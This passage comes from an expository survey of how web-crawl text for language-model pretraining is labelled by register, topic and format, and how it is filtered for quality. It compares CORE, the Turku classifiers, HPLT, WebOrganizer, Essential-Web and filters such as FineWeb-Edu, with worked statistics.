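Location had the largest effect on the filters that identify English. CLD2, one of these filters, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Topic explains part of this difference, since 29% of the East Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring group that sells equipment. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores after the regression controlled for topic and length. The filters sometimes mistook English for another language when it contained local names, and many of the pages were in fact bilingual. Developers usually apply these filters to whole documents, so if an Osaka hotel describes itself in both English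 and Japanese on one page, the filter may remove the whole page.

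## Registers identified by linguists and by trained classifiers

A website's address rarely shows what kind of writing a page contains, so a person or a trained program has to classify the page by its text. Linguists define a register by its situation, including who is writing to whom, whether readers can reply, and what the writer wants to achieve. The wording tends to follow from the situation. Egbert, Biber and Davies, in *Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification*, give the example of interactive registers, where people need "I" and "you" to address one another. "Genre" refers to conventions of form, such as the "Dear" that opens a business letter, but people who build classifiers mostly use the two words interchangeably.

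Where a printed text appears usually gives a clue to its register, as with a recipe in a cookbook or a match report in a newspaper's sports section. In *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, Biber, Egbert and Davies point out that web pages often lack such clues. A search for "horses" finds an encyclopedia article, but also a page of fun horse facts for children and a university's page about its horse project, whose registers are harder to name. Many pages also serve more than one purpose. For instance, a travel article about a bike ride across England tells a story and describes the route for readers who might want to try it.

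### How 908 people labelled 48,571 pages

The three linguists built the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE) from Google results. In November and December 2012 they searched for very common three-word phrases, such as "is not the", and saved 800 to 1,000 links for each, hoping to reach beyond the pages that Google ranks highest. They then drew 53,424 addresses at random, all from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand and all with at least 75 words of text. When they downloaded the pages seven months later, 3,713 were no longer available and another 1,140 consisted mostly of pictures, which left 48,571 pages.

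In the first of ten pilot studies, coders chose a register directly from a list and often disagreed. The team therefore replaced the list with a series of simpler questions:

1. Did the text originate in speech or in writing?
2. If in writing, is it a discussion among several people, or does it have an author who doesn't interact with readers?
3. If it has such an author, is the main purpose to narrate events, describe information, express an opinion, persuade with facts, give instructions or express something lyrically?
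4. Which specific register fits best, from a short list such as recipe or technical support?

The team recruited 908 coders through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 11 cents per page. Four coders classified each page. In the table, a page belongs to a register if at least three of them chose that register.

| Register | Typical page | Share of pages | Agreement (kappa) |
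|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | News report, personal blog | 31.2% | 0.51 |
| Informational description | Description of a place or product | 14.5% | 0.37 |
| Opinion | Opinion blog, review | 11.2% | 0.36 |
| Interactive discussion | Forum | 6.4% | 0.86 |
| How-to | Instructions, recipe | 2.3% | 0.47 |
| Informational persuasion | Description with intent to sell | 1.6% | 0.26 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics | 1.2% | 0.82 |
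| Spoken | Interview | 0.7% | 0.46 |
| Mixed (votes split) | | 29.2% | |
| No agreement | | 1.6% | |

Kappa measures how far coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − E)/(1 − E)

P is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The overall kappa was 0.47. Based on the published vote counts, two randomly chosen coders agreed about 60% of the time, compared with roughly 24% expected by chance. For the specific registers in the last step, kappa was 0.40.

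News and sports reports alone made up 21.4% of the pages. Encyclopedia articles made up less than 1% and research articles 0.4%, although both are prominent in search results and in linguists' collections.

The low figure for persuasion depends heavily on how many coders have to agree. Its share is 1.6% if three must, and at least 12% if one is enough. All four coders saw persuasion on 216 pages, but only one of the four saw it on another 4,506. The team had also removed the advertisements beside the main text, and the minimum length excluded sales pages with little besides photos.

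### Mixed pages or disagreement

Biber and his colleagues interpret most split votes as a sign that the page itself mixes registers. Of the 28 possible pairs of the eight registers, only seven were common among pages with a two-against-two vote. Narrative with informational description accounted for 31% of these pages, and narrative with opinion for 29%.

That pattern is weaker evidence of mixed pages because narrative, description and opinion are the three most common registers, so coders who disagreed would often produce the same pairs. More than half of the "mixed" pages also had votes split two, one and one, which could easily mean that people found the page hard to classify. Egbert and colleagues call the mixed categories exploratory. Examples like the bike ride leave little doubt that mixed pages exist, but 29.2% is probably too high an estimate of their share.

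CORE is a benchmark for studies of Common Crawl, but it doesn't measure what Common Crawl contains, because Google's ranking influenced which pages were included and the sample covers only English pages from five countries in 2012. It is useful here mainly for showing how much disagreement to expect when people assign the labels.

### The Turku classifiers

A group at the University of Turku in Finland has trained classifiers on CORE's labels and extended the scheme to other languages. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) introduced labelled French and Swedish pages. *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues, 2024) presented a collection of 72,504 labelled pages in 16 languages. Its scheme has nine main registers (CORE's eight plus machine-translated text) and 16 narrower ones.

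The team built the classifier by taking XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on filtered Common Crawl text in 100 languages, and training it further on the labelled pages in English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish. The classifier reads the first 512 tokens of a page, calculates a separate probability for each register, and assigns every label whose probability exceeds a threshold. A page can therefore get several labels, or none. One Swedish page in the collection begins with a blogger describing breakfast before a day of berry picking and ends with a recipe for scrambled eggs, and its correct labels include both narrative blog and recipe.

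The team measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels that the program finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier's F1 score, averaged across the five training languages, was 77% over all 25 labels and 79% for the main registers alone. If every register counts equally, however rare, the score over all 25 labels falls to 71%, so the classifier does worse on some of the rare registers. These include lyrics and spoken text, which models trained on one language identified very poorly because the smaller collections had too few examples. Models trained on several languages did much better. Recipes and encyclopedia articles are also rare, but earlier classifiers recognised them well because their wording is so distinctive.

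F1 averaged 66% across the 11 languages without training pages, ranging from 51% for Japanese to 82% for Urdu. Some of these test sets are very small (100 pages for Japanese).

When the team put all mixed pages into a single "mix" class instead of allowing several labels per page, the average score fell from 77% to 72%. Henriksson and colleagues found that telling mixed pages from unmixed ones was harder than naming the registers of a mixed page. A classifier's estimate of how many pages are mixed therefore deserves particular caution.

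Larger models and longer reading windows made almost no difference, and scores stayed below about 80%. The team attributes this to ambiguous pages. Tests in which two experts labelled the same pages support that explanation. The experts' agreement was 78% for French, 80% for Finnish and 84% for Swedish, which suggests that a program has little room to improve on these labels. The team also removed the 24% of pages with the most doubtful labels, and the score on the rest rose to around 90%. This is weaker evidence, because the tool that selected those pages flags strong conflicts between the human label and a model's prediction, so removing them would raise the score whatever caused the conflicts.

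### Registers in samples from Common Crawl

*Towards better structured and less noisy Web data* (Laippala, Salmela and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a direct count of registers in Common Crawl. To test an earlier classifier, the team had people label random Common Crawl pages in eight languages. These are the register shares for three of those languages, calculated from the published counts.

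| Register | Catalan (111 pages) | Hindi (161 pages) | Indonesian (1,190 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 31% | 51% | 20% |
| Informational description | 37% | 16% | 13% |
| Informational persuasion | 10% | 7% | 11% |
| Opinion | 9% | 4% | 7% |
| How-to | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Interactive discussion | 2% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Machine-translated | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Mixed | 2% | 8% | 42% |
| Lyrical, spoken or no label | 5% | 8% | 1% |

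Persuasion's share is 7% to 11%, compared with 1.6% in CORE. This fits the observation by Henriksson's team that Common Crawl contains more commercial pages and legal notices than Google results do. But some of the gap must come from the counting rule, because here one person's judgment was enough to count a text as persuasion. The samples are also small, so the margin of error for the 37% in Catalan is about 9 percentage points.

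The share of mixed pages is 42% in Indonesian but only 2% in Catalan, which is hard to believe. The annotators probably differed in how readily they gave a second label. This affects the whole column, because a news report that also got an opinion label counts as mixed, which lowers the share of narrative.

Laippala and colleagues then used the classifier to label 351 million documents in 14 languages from the multilingual corpus OSCAR. Narrative and informational description were the most frequent registers in most languages. In Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Urdu, the classifier labelled the vast majority of documents as narrative, whereas people had given that label to only half of the Hindi pages. The classifier may default to the most common label in languages it was not trained on, or the filters may have removed other kinds of page. The team left this question for later work.

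Such counts can differ widely, as they do for song lyrics. The classifier labelled 164,105 of 214 million English documents as lyrical, or 0.08%. In CORE the share was 1.2%, about 16 times as high. Google may have favoured lyrics pages, the cleaning program may have mistaken short lines for menus, or the classifier may have missed many lyrics pages.

### Register shares in HPLT

The largest collection with register labels comes from HPLT (High Performance Language Technologies), a European project that builds corpora from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes the second release, which the project labelled with the Turku classifier. The register shares in its English text differ from CORE's mainly in the two largest registers.

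| Register | CORE | HPLT, English |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 31.2% | 18.1% |
| Informational description | 14.5% | 27.1% |
| Interactive discussion | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| How-to | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| More than one register | 29.2% | 23.6% |

Google's results may well contain more news than a broad crawl. But coders disagreed a lot about what counts as informational description, so a classifier that defines it slightly differently could also move many pages between that category and news. The HPLT figures also depend on the 0.4 threshold. A higher threshold would leave fewer pages with several labels and more with none.

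These shares pool the text from both archives, so they are not shares of Common Crawl alone. *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (2024), on the first HPLT release, reports that the Internet Archive's part contains text missing from other web corpora. *DHPLT* (2026), which describes datasets for studying how words change their meaning, reports that every HPLT document can be traced to a specific crawl. Researchers could therefore calculate the shares for Common Crawl alone from the documents.

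HPLT labels only the 100 languages in XLM-RoBERTa's training data, and *HPLT 3.0* (2025) notes that some languages in the third release have no labels. The Turku group has tested the classifier on 16 languages, and most of the languages with labels are not among them.

### Evidence on change between crawls

No one seems to have published a series of register shares across Common Crawl snapshots. The nearest evidence comes from a different crawler. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) compares pages in seven South Slavic languages collected in 2024, mostly from national top-level domains such as .si and .hr, with a similar collection from 2021 and 2022. A classifier gave each text one of nine labels, or "mix" if its confidence was below 80%.

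In 2024, news made up more than 70% of the texts in Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin, but 30% to 40% in Croatian and Slovenian. Promotional text made up 12% to 20% in Bulgarian, Croatian and Slovenian. It was also more common in those three languages in the earlier collection, so this difference between countries seems fairly stable. The paper doesn't compare each register's share between the two dates.

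On average, 82% of the texts in the newer collection had no close match in the older one. The mix of registers can stay stable despite this turnover, since a news site can replace all its articles and still publish news.

Subtracting the older register shares from the newer ones would be risky, even though Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues used nearly the same software both times. For the second collection, they improved the removal of near copies and extended their manual check of the largest websites from two languages to all seven. In the languages where they compared the results, this check removed about 1% of the texts from the first collection and 15% from the second, mostly machine-generated or machine-translated text. The published register shares cover only the texts that remained after these removals, which were much larger in 2024.

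HPLT's crawl dates have their own problems as a time series. Many languages have no documents from 2013, and the balance between the two archives may differ from year to year. The third release also removed duplicates across the whole collection, so a tutorial that stayed online unchanged for ten years would probably count in only one of those years, while a news site would contribute new articles every year. News would then look more common relative to tutorials than it was in any single crawl.

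### How to measure a change in registers

A better study would draw random captures from the WARC files of every snapshot since 2017, when Common Crawl adopted its current method of ranking sites. It would use the same text extractor and classifier version for every snapshot and keep duplicates. With 10,000 English pages per snapshot, the margin of error for a register with a 15% share would be about 0.7 percentage points, or somewhat more if many pages came from the same websites.

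People would also have to label some pages from each period, because the classifier's errors may change along with the web. Suppose that it recognises a share s of the true sales pages and wrongly labels a share f of all other pages as sales text. If it labels a share q of the sample as sales text, the true share is

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of advertising pages, mislabels 4% of other pages as advertising, and labels 12% of all pages as advertising. The true share is then 10.5%. If the mislabeling rate later rises to 6%, for example because other pages start to sound more like advertising, the classifier will label 13.8% of all pages as advertising even though the true share has not changed.

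Even a correct series would combine changes in what websites publish with changes in which websites the crawler visits. Let w be a website's share of captures and r the share of its captured pages that belong to a given register. The register's overall share is R = Σ w·r, and the change between two snapshots splits exactly into two parts:

ΔR = Σ Δw·r̄ + Σ w̄·Δr

Bars denote averages over the two snapshots. The first sum covers changes in the mix of websites, such as when sites ban CCBot or crawl budgets change. For example, if a newspaper's share of captures falls from 4% to 2% while 90% of its pages remain news, this reduces the overall share of news by 1.8 percentage points. The second sum covers changes within websites. These are more likely to come from the publishers, although the crawler may also have picked different pages from the same site.

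## Topics and page formats labelled by language models

People labelled every page used to train the Turku classifiers. Newer projects use a large language model instead, which can label far more pages than a team of people could. Running such a model on billions of pages would cost too much, so it labels only a sample. A small classifier trained on those labels then labels the whole corpus.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used labels from language models to sort a filtered English corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format. Its tool, WebOrganizer, has 24 categories of each.

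### How WebOrganizer labels a page

The team drafted its categories after looking at web directories, Wikipedia's subject headings and the most frequent websites. It then had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, label sample pages, and it revised the definitions where the labels were uncertain. For instance, it merged comment sections and discussion forums because models did not clearly separate them. The categories therefore partly reflect which kinds of page a language model can distinguish.

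The labelling has four steps, which the team carried out separately for topics and formats:

1. The large model receives a page's address, up to 50,000 characters of its text, the 24 category descriptions in random order and five worked examples of difficult cases. It answers with a letter from A to X.
2. The team records the probability that the model gave to each letter, so a page might be 70% tutorial and 30% personal blog.
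3. A classifier with 140 million parameters learns to reproduce these probabilities. It trains on a million pages labelled by a cheaper 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then on 80,000 pages labelled by the 405-billion-parameter one.
4. The classifier reads up to 8,192 tokens of every page in the corpus and assigns the most probable category.

The article on pruning apple trees would probably get the topic Home & Hobbies and the format Tutorial. Less obviously, a detailed description of a tourist destination counts as History, a page about health insurance as Finance & Business, and a newspaper interview as Audio Transcript. Each page gets one topic and one format, so the Swedish blog post that ends in a recipe for scrambled eggs would have to be labelled as either a blog post or a recipe.

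These are the 12 largest topics and formats by share of tokens.

| Topic | Share | Format | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1% | Personal Blog | 22.9% |
| Politics | 7.9% | Product Page | 11.5% |
| Finance & Business | 7.5% | News Article | 9.0% |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3% | Comment Section | 8.3% |
| Health | 6.5% | Content Listing | 7.9% |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9% | Nonfiction Writing | 6.6% |
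| Education & Jobs | 5.5% | Knowledge Article | 3.6% |
| Literature | 4.9% | Tutorial | 3.6% |
| Social Life | 4.8% | News (Org.) | 3.4% |
| Religion | 4.8% | Listicle | 3.1% |
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | Academic Writing | 2.7% |
| Food & Dining | 3.6% | Audio Transcript | 2.5% |

The text is spread fairly evenly over the topics. Smaller topics such as Software Development, History, and Fashion & Beauty have about 2% each, and only Industrial (1.7%) and Adult (1.1%) are clearly below that. The text is spread much less evenly over the formats. The top five hold 60% of the tokens, while Q&A Forum has 0.8%, Documentation 0.6% and FAQ 0.4%.

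### How accurate the labels are

The team tested the small classifiers on 10,000 pages that the largest Llama model had labelled, but counted only pages on which that model was at least 75% confident. This excluded 14% of the pages for topic and 21% for format, though the corpus shares include such pages. The classifiers matched the large model's topic label on 93.5% of the remaining pages and its format label on 91.8%. In the worst category, agreement was 87.1% for topics and 80.5% for formats.

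Accuracy over all pages must be lower. If the classifiers matched the large model on half of the uncertain pages, their overall accuracy would be about 87% for topics and 83% for formats. Perfect agreement isn't possible, because the large model gave a different answer on 2% to 3% of the confident pages when the categories and examples came in a different order.

This test measures how well a small model reproduces a large one's labels, and it included no labels from people. Some formats are also hard to judge from the text alone. A News Article must come from journalists at a news organisation, and a Knowledge Article from a moderated platform or a reputable source, but a page that only sounds like one of these could easily get the label. The page's web address helps more with formats than with topics. When the team withheld it, accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points for formats and 1.4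 for topics.

### Why topic says little about format

If most health pages were tutorials and most politics pages were news, one set of labels would be almost enough. Wettig and colleagues measured the overlap with normalised mutual information:

NMI = 2·I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F))

H(T) and H(F) are the entropies of topic and format, which measure how hard each label is to guess without knowing the other. I(T; F) is how much learning one label reduces the uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 if topic and format are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For WebOrganizer it is about 0.10. Based on the shares above, the uncertainty about a page's format is about 3.9 bits, and learning its topic removes about 0.4 bits.

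The value is low partly because people blog about, sell and discuss almost any subject, and partly because the prompt tells the large model to ignore format when it chooses a topic and to ignore topic when it chooses a format. The prompt includes the example that a research paper about legal issues is not a legal notice. Some topics and formats still often occur together, most obviously Software Development and Documentation.

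The team also had a program sort the corpus into 24 clusters of similar documents. These clusters matched the topics (0.46) much better than the formats (0.13), and the result was nearly the same with 576 clusters. A researcher who tracks such clusters across snapshots would therefore mostly see changes in topic, and could miss a shift from blogs to product pages.

### Essential-Web and its twelve labels

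*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) applies the same method to a much larger corpus, with 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens from 101 snapshots between 2013 and 2024. Essential AI, a company in San Francisco, gave every document labels in twelve categories:

- subject, at three levels of detail, from an open counterpart of the Dewey Decimal System that libraries use (5 is science, 51 mathematics and 512 algebra)
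- document type, once by the company's own list and once by WebOrganizer's 24 formats
- the kind of knowledge and the kind of thinking that the text demonstrates
- depth of reasoning, technical correctness and the education a reader needs
- faults in the extracted text, such as leftover code or missing content

Each category also allows a second label, so a page can be both a tutorial and a list of frequently asked questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct labelled 104.6 million documents. A model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on a sample of these labelled documents, then labelled the full corpus in about a week on 512 processors.

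The company measured accuracy as agreement with two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random documents. It used a version of kappa that counts two annotations as agreeing if they share at least one label. Kappa was 0.88 for WebOrganizer's formats and for the broadest subject level, but 0.63 for the finest subject level and 0.27 for extraction faults. Kappa was low for extraction faults even though the models agreed on 79% of documents, because most documents have no such faults and the models would have agreed on 71% by chance.

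Essential AI also compared models' labels with those of six people, who labelled 1,150 documents by subject, format, depth of reasoning and education level, with three people on each half. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, about the same as among CORE's coders. Each of the six agreed more with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with DeepSeek-V3, another large model, than with either of the other people in their group. Kappa between the two models was 0.81.

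The company uses this result to justify using models as the reference. The result does suggest that the models' labels lie near the middle of what people would choose. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and measuring their agreement can't reveal those.

A better check uses websites whose subject is known. The company's staff picked 42 sites that are almost entirely about mathematics, and the small model labelled 97.6% of their pages as mathematics. The model therefore misses few mathematics pages on such sites, but this check doesn't measure how often it wrongly labels other pages as mathematics.

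The paper reports only two shares of the whole corpus. Mathematics makes up about 0.5% of documents, and computer science and software make up 7.5%.

### Labels for every captured page

In October 2025 the Common Crawl foundation added its own labels, described in *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025). They mark pages as medical, educational, technological or scientific, using classifiers from GneissWeb, IBM's recipe for judging web documents as training data. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* reports that all four classifiers run on fastText, a simple and very fast method based on words and short phrases, and that the annotations cover every fetched page. The annotations also come in a version for hosts, so a user could find all the hosts where most of the high-quality pages are medical.

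The announcement does not give each label's share. The four labels could not describe a whole snapshot, because they leave out sport, politics, shopping and most other subjects.

For its Olmo 3 language model, the Allen Institute for AI, which helped to develop WebOrganizer, made a faster fastText version of WebOrganizer's topic classifier. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the institute used it to divide 8 trillion tokens into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each, but did not label formats. *propella-1* (2026) presents small models that label many properties of a document at once, and a set of labels for more than three billion documents. The models cover 57 languages, whereas WebOrganizer and Essential-Web describe only English text. The same filtering process produced different quality profiles in different languages, so the English shares are probably a poor guide to the Polish or Hindi part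 of a snapshot, for example.

### Why the shares disagree

These figures describe text that had already been filtered, so none of them is a share of Common Crawl itself. Essential-Web has the clearest record of how much the filtering removes.

| Step | Removed at this step | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| 101 raw snapshots | | 248.4 billion |
| Exact copies within a snapshot | 32.1% | 168.7 billion |
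| Exact copies across snapshots | 45.6% | 91.7 billion |
| Near copies within a snapshot | 23.1% | 70.5 billion |
| Languages other than English | 50.8% | 34.8 billion |
| Low-quality documents | 32.1% | 23.6 billion |

Fewer than one document in ten is left. WebOrganizer's corpus similarly retains 200 billion of 1.64 trillion raw tokens. Filtering also changes the mix of subjects. The rules that Lucy and colleagues tested removed far more pages from women's fashion sites than from legal sites, so fashion may well make up more of the raw snapshots than its 2% share of WebOrganizer's corpus. Essential-Web exempts pages that look like mathematics or code from several of its rules, which increases the share of both.

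A subject's share of the corpus can differ widely depending on whether it is measured in pages or tokens. Essential AI used its labels to assemble a collection of documents on science, engineering, medicine and computing, which has 4.2% of the corpus's documents (a billion) but 7.3% of its tokens (1.74 trillion). Documents in a collection of programming pages are more than three times as long as average, so they make up 0.18% of the corpus's documents but 0.6% of its tokens. The company selected documents for these collections partly for their reasoning, which favours long texts, so the gap for a whole subject would probably be smaller.

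Category boundaries matter at least as much. The Washington Post put 15% of C4's classified tokens under technology, while WebOrganizer's three computing topics (Software, Software Development and Hardware) total about 7%. The Post labelled whole websites, whereas WebOrganizer labels each page. Personal blogs have 3.8% of tokens in the Post's count but 22.9% in WebOrganizer's. A page that reads like a personal blog can be on a site that the Post put in another category, and WebOrganizer's personal blog label may also cover informal prose that fits no other label.

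Religion, a subject with fairly clear limits, is about 5% in both. Even mathematics overlaps with other subjects, though. Essential-Web's labels classify only 61.9% of the documents in FineMath 3+, a well-known mathematics corpus, as mathematics, and many of the others are about physics or economics.

### How formats compare with registers

The table matches CORE's registers to WebOrganizer's formats as closely as their definitions allow. The CORE column counts pages on which at least three coders agreed, while the WebOrganizer column counts tokens.

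| Register | Closest formats | CORE | WebOrganizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative and opinion | Personal Blog, News Article, News (Org.), Nonfiction Writing, User Review | 42.4% | 43.8% |
| Informational description | Knowledge Article, Academic Writing, both "About" formats, Legal Notices, FAQ | 14.5% | 10.1% |
| Interactive discussion | Comment Section, Q&A Forum | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| How-to | Tutorial, Customer Support | 2.3% | 4.4% |
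| Informational persuasion | Product Page, Spam / Ads | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| Lyrical | Part of Creative Writing | 1.2% | 1.9% at most |
| Spoken | Audio Transcript | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| No close match | Content Listing, Structured Data, Truncated | | 10.9% |

Discussion matches most closely in meaning, since a series of posts by several people is easy to recognise. Its share may be larger in WebOrganizer because discussion pages are long and WebOrganizer's shares count tokens, while CORE's count pages. Length may also explain some of the gap for spoken text, since interviews and transcripts tend to be long, and for research papers, which make up 0.4% of CORE's pages but belong to a format with 2.7% of WebOrganizer's tokens.

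Narrative and opinion share a row because WebOrganizer's Personal Blog format covers both, though linguists separate a blogger's account of a holiday from the same blogger's attack on a tax. The row's near-identical totals are partly a coincidence, because CORE counts mixed pages separately and many of those combine narrative with opinion. The shares for news alone differ a lot, with news and sports reports making up 21.4% of CORE's pages and News Article 9.0% of WebOrganizer's tokens. The Google results used to build CORE may have favoured news, and WebOrganizer puts editorials, long reads and interviews in other formats.

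The gap between CORE and WebOrganizer is largest for persuasion. CORE's coders had to decide whether a page's author was trying to sell something, and they often disagreed. WebOrganizer's product page format depends on what a page contains rather than its author's intent, and it includes descriptions of university courses. Counting every page that at least one of four coders called persuasive raises CORE's share to at least 12%, close to WebOrganizer's figure. Much of the apparent difference could therefore come from the definitions, although Google probably also returned fewer sales pages.

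No one seems to have labelled the same pages with both WebOrganizer's and CORE's categories. Running WebOrganizer's classifier on CORE's 48,571 pages would show directly how the two sets of categories correspond.

### No published breakdown by snapshot

WebOrganizer's topic and format shares combine pages from different years. The pages come from a collection of 89 snapshots that ends in late 2022, so nearly all of them predate ChatGPT.

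Essential AI's Essential-Web dataset runs to September 2024. *Essential-Web*, the paper describing it, lists the snapshot among the details stored with each document. Anyone could therefore count topics and formats by snapshot, but nobody seems to have published such a count. It would have the same problem as a count based on HPLT's third release, because Essential AI removed exact copies across all snapshots, so text that stays online unchanged counts in only one of them.

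The GneissWeb annotations avoid this problem because they cover every fetched page, but they could show changes only in their four subjects. A complete account of the changes would require a random sample from every snapshot, as a study of registers would, but labelling the pages would take little computing time. Essential AI's small model labels about 70 documents per second on one processor, so it could label 10,000 pages from each of 101 snapshots in about four hours.

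## Quality scores and harmful content

Developers use quality scores to decide whether a page is worth training on, which topic and format labels don't indicate. They compute these scores by counting surface features of the text, comparing it with Wikipedia or other examples they like, or predicting how a large language model would rate it. These methods often disagree, so the share of "good" text in a snapshot depends heavily on the method.

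The garden centre's article on pruning apple trees illustrates how each method works. Suppose an extractor turns it into 30 lines with about 600 words. Twenty lines are sentences that end in punctuation, eight are headings or labels of fewer than 30 characters, and the label "Buy secateurs" appears twice.

### Surface rules

The simplest filters just count things. The rules for MassiveText, the corpus behind DeepMind's Gopher model, check how many words a page has, whether it contains very common words and how much it repeats. C4's rules check for end punctuation and very short pages, among other things.

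Developers have mostly chosen the thresholds by looking through pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe a more systematic method in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They compared two versions of a 2013 snapshot on more than 50 statistics. One version had produced a clearly worse model, and where that version had many more documents beyond a certain value, they set a threshold. This gave 16 candidate rules, and they kept the three that helped most in test training runs.

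| FineWeb discards a page if | Tokens removed | Pruning article |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12% of lines end in punctuation | 10.1% | 67%, passes |
| At least 10% of characters are in repeated lines | 12.5% | About 1%, passes |
| At least 67% of lines have fewer than 30 characters | 3.7% | 27%, passes |

The three rules together remove about 22% of tokens. C4's punctuation rule alone removes about 30%, so FineWeb's builders left it out.

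The pruning article passes only because the extractor removed the page's menu. If 70 menu items had stayed in the text, 78 of 100 lines would have fewer than 30 characters, and FineWeb would discard the page.

Surface rules work badly on technical text, probably because code and formulas have short lines, odd symbols and little punctuation. The AI company Reflection tested the usual MassiveText-style rules on web pages about mathematics, code and science that it had selected to train its Beam model. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each group. The pages came from other companies' crawls as well as Common Crawl, but there is no obvious reason why the rules would do better on Common Crawl alone.

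### Likeness to Wikipedia

CCNet, a pipeline that Facebook researchers published in 2020, ranks pages by how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia can predict them. The model gives each token a probability based on the few tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

PPL = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, their product is one in a million and the perplexity is about 32. On average, predicting each token is as uncertain as picking among 32 equally likely tokens. Text that reads more like Wikipedia has a lower perplexity.

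Users of this method sort the pages into bands, often three of equal size. Some corpus builders keep only pages with low perplexity. CCNet itself excluded nothing on this basis, on the grounds that some lower-ranked text could still be useful for particular purposes.

The pruning article would probably fall in the middle band. Wikipedia rarely contains instructions, so the model would assign a lower probability to "cut just above an outward-facing bud" than to a sentence about where apple trees originated.

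### Likeness to chosen examples

The DCLM classifier comes from DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing ways to filter Common Crawl. Its positive examples are instructions with model answers and highly rated posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negative examples are ordinary pages from the filtered corpus RefinedWeb.

The classifier uses fastText, which learns a list of numbers for every word and every pair of neighbouring words, averages these over the page, and turns the average into a probability that the page belongs with the positive examples. It can therefore pick up any wording that separates the positive examples from the negative ones, even if that wording has little to do with quality. The pruning article would probably score highly because it addresses the reader as "you" and explains a task step by step.

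### Ratings of educational value

FineWeb-Edu's classifier imitates the judgment of a language model. Penedo and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 random FineWeb pages from one early 2024 snapshot for educational value. It awarded points one criterion at a time, up to five.
2. The prompt told the model to think of primary and middle school pupils, because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages such as research abstracts.
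3. A much smaller program learned to predict these ratings from 410,000 of the pages.
4. The program scored all of FineWeb, and the team rounded the scores and kept every page with at least a 3.

A pruning article that scores 2.6 is included, while one that scores 2.4 is not. At this threshold, the program reached an F1 score of 82% on the remaining 50,000 pages. The F1 score measures its agreement with Llama, and no people rated the pages.

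Such classifiers may reward an encyclopedic style more than educational content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) investigates this by having a program rephrase existing web text, though it describes its numbers as approximate. Poor performance in some languages is a clearer problem. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compares classifiers' scores for Portuguese pages with ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. FineWeb-Edu's classifier had an F1 score of 0.45 to 0.50, while one trained on Portuguese reached 0.77.

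### How much text survives

FineWeb's published counts of the tokens left after each stage are totals for 96 snapshots. The figure for a threshold of 2 comes from *GneissWeb* (2025).

| Stage | Tokens left | Share of first row |
|---|---|---|
| English pages after an adult-site blocklist and MassiveText's rules | 36 trillion | 100% |
| Near copies removed within each snapshot | 20 trillion | 56% |
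| Most of C4's rules and FineWeb's own (FineWeb) | 15 trillion | 42% |
| Educational score of at least 2 | 5.4 trillion | 15% |
| Educational score of at least 3 (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion | 4% |

The first row is already far from raw text because it excludes non-English pages and the worst English ones. Reflection's figures for general English web text start earlier, before any surface rules. Removing near copies cut the text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion. Surface rules then reduced it to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier to 6.7 trillion, or 7% of the original total.

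Text extraction comes before these steps and also removes a lot of text. *ReScraper* (2026) presents a model that extracts and cleans web pages in one step. On its test pages, extraction removed 58% of the tokens, while deleting whole pages removed only another 6% of the original tokens.

These survival rates don't measure how much good writing the web contains. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both extraction and filtering with a language model that follows a written description of useful training data. The model turns a page's raw HTML into training text or discards the page. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method yields 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as the method used for NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus. This implies that Nemotron-CC's method yields about ten times as many tokens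 as DCLM's.

A large model would be too slow to run on the whole archive, so Liang also describes a cascade of three small models that imitates it. The cascade's decision to keep or discard a page matches the large model's 94.6% of the time. It produced Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens, about 13 times the size of FineWeb-Edu.

### How Nemotron-CC combines three classifiers

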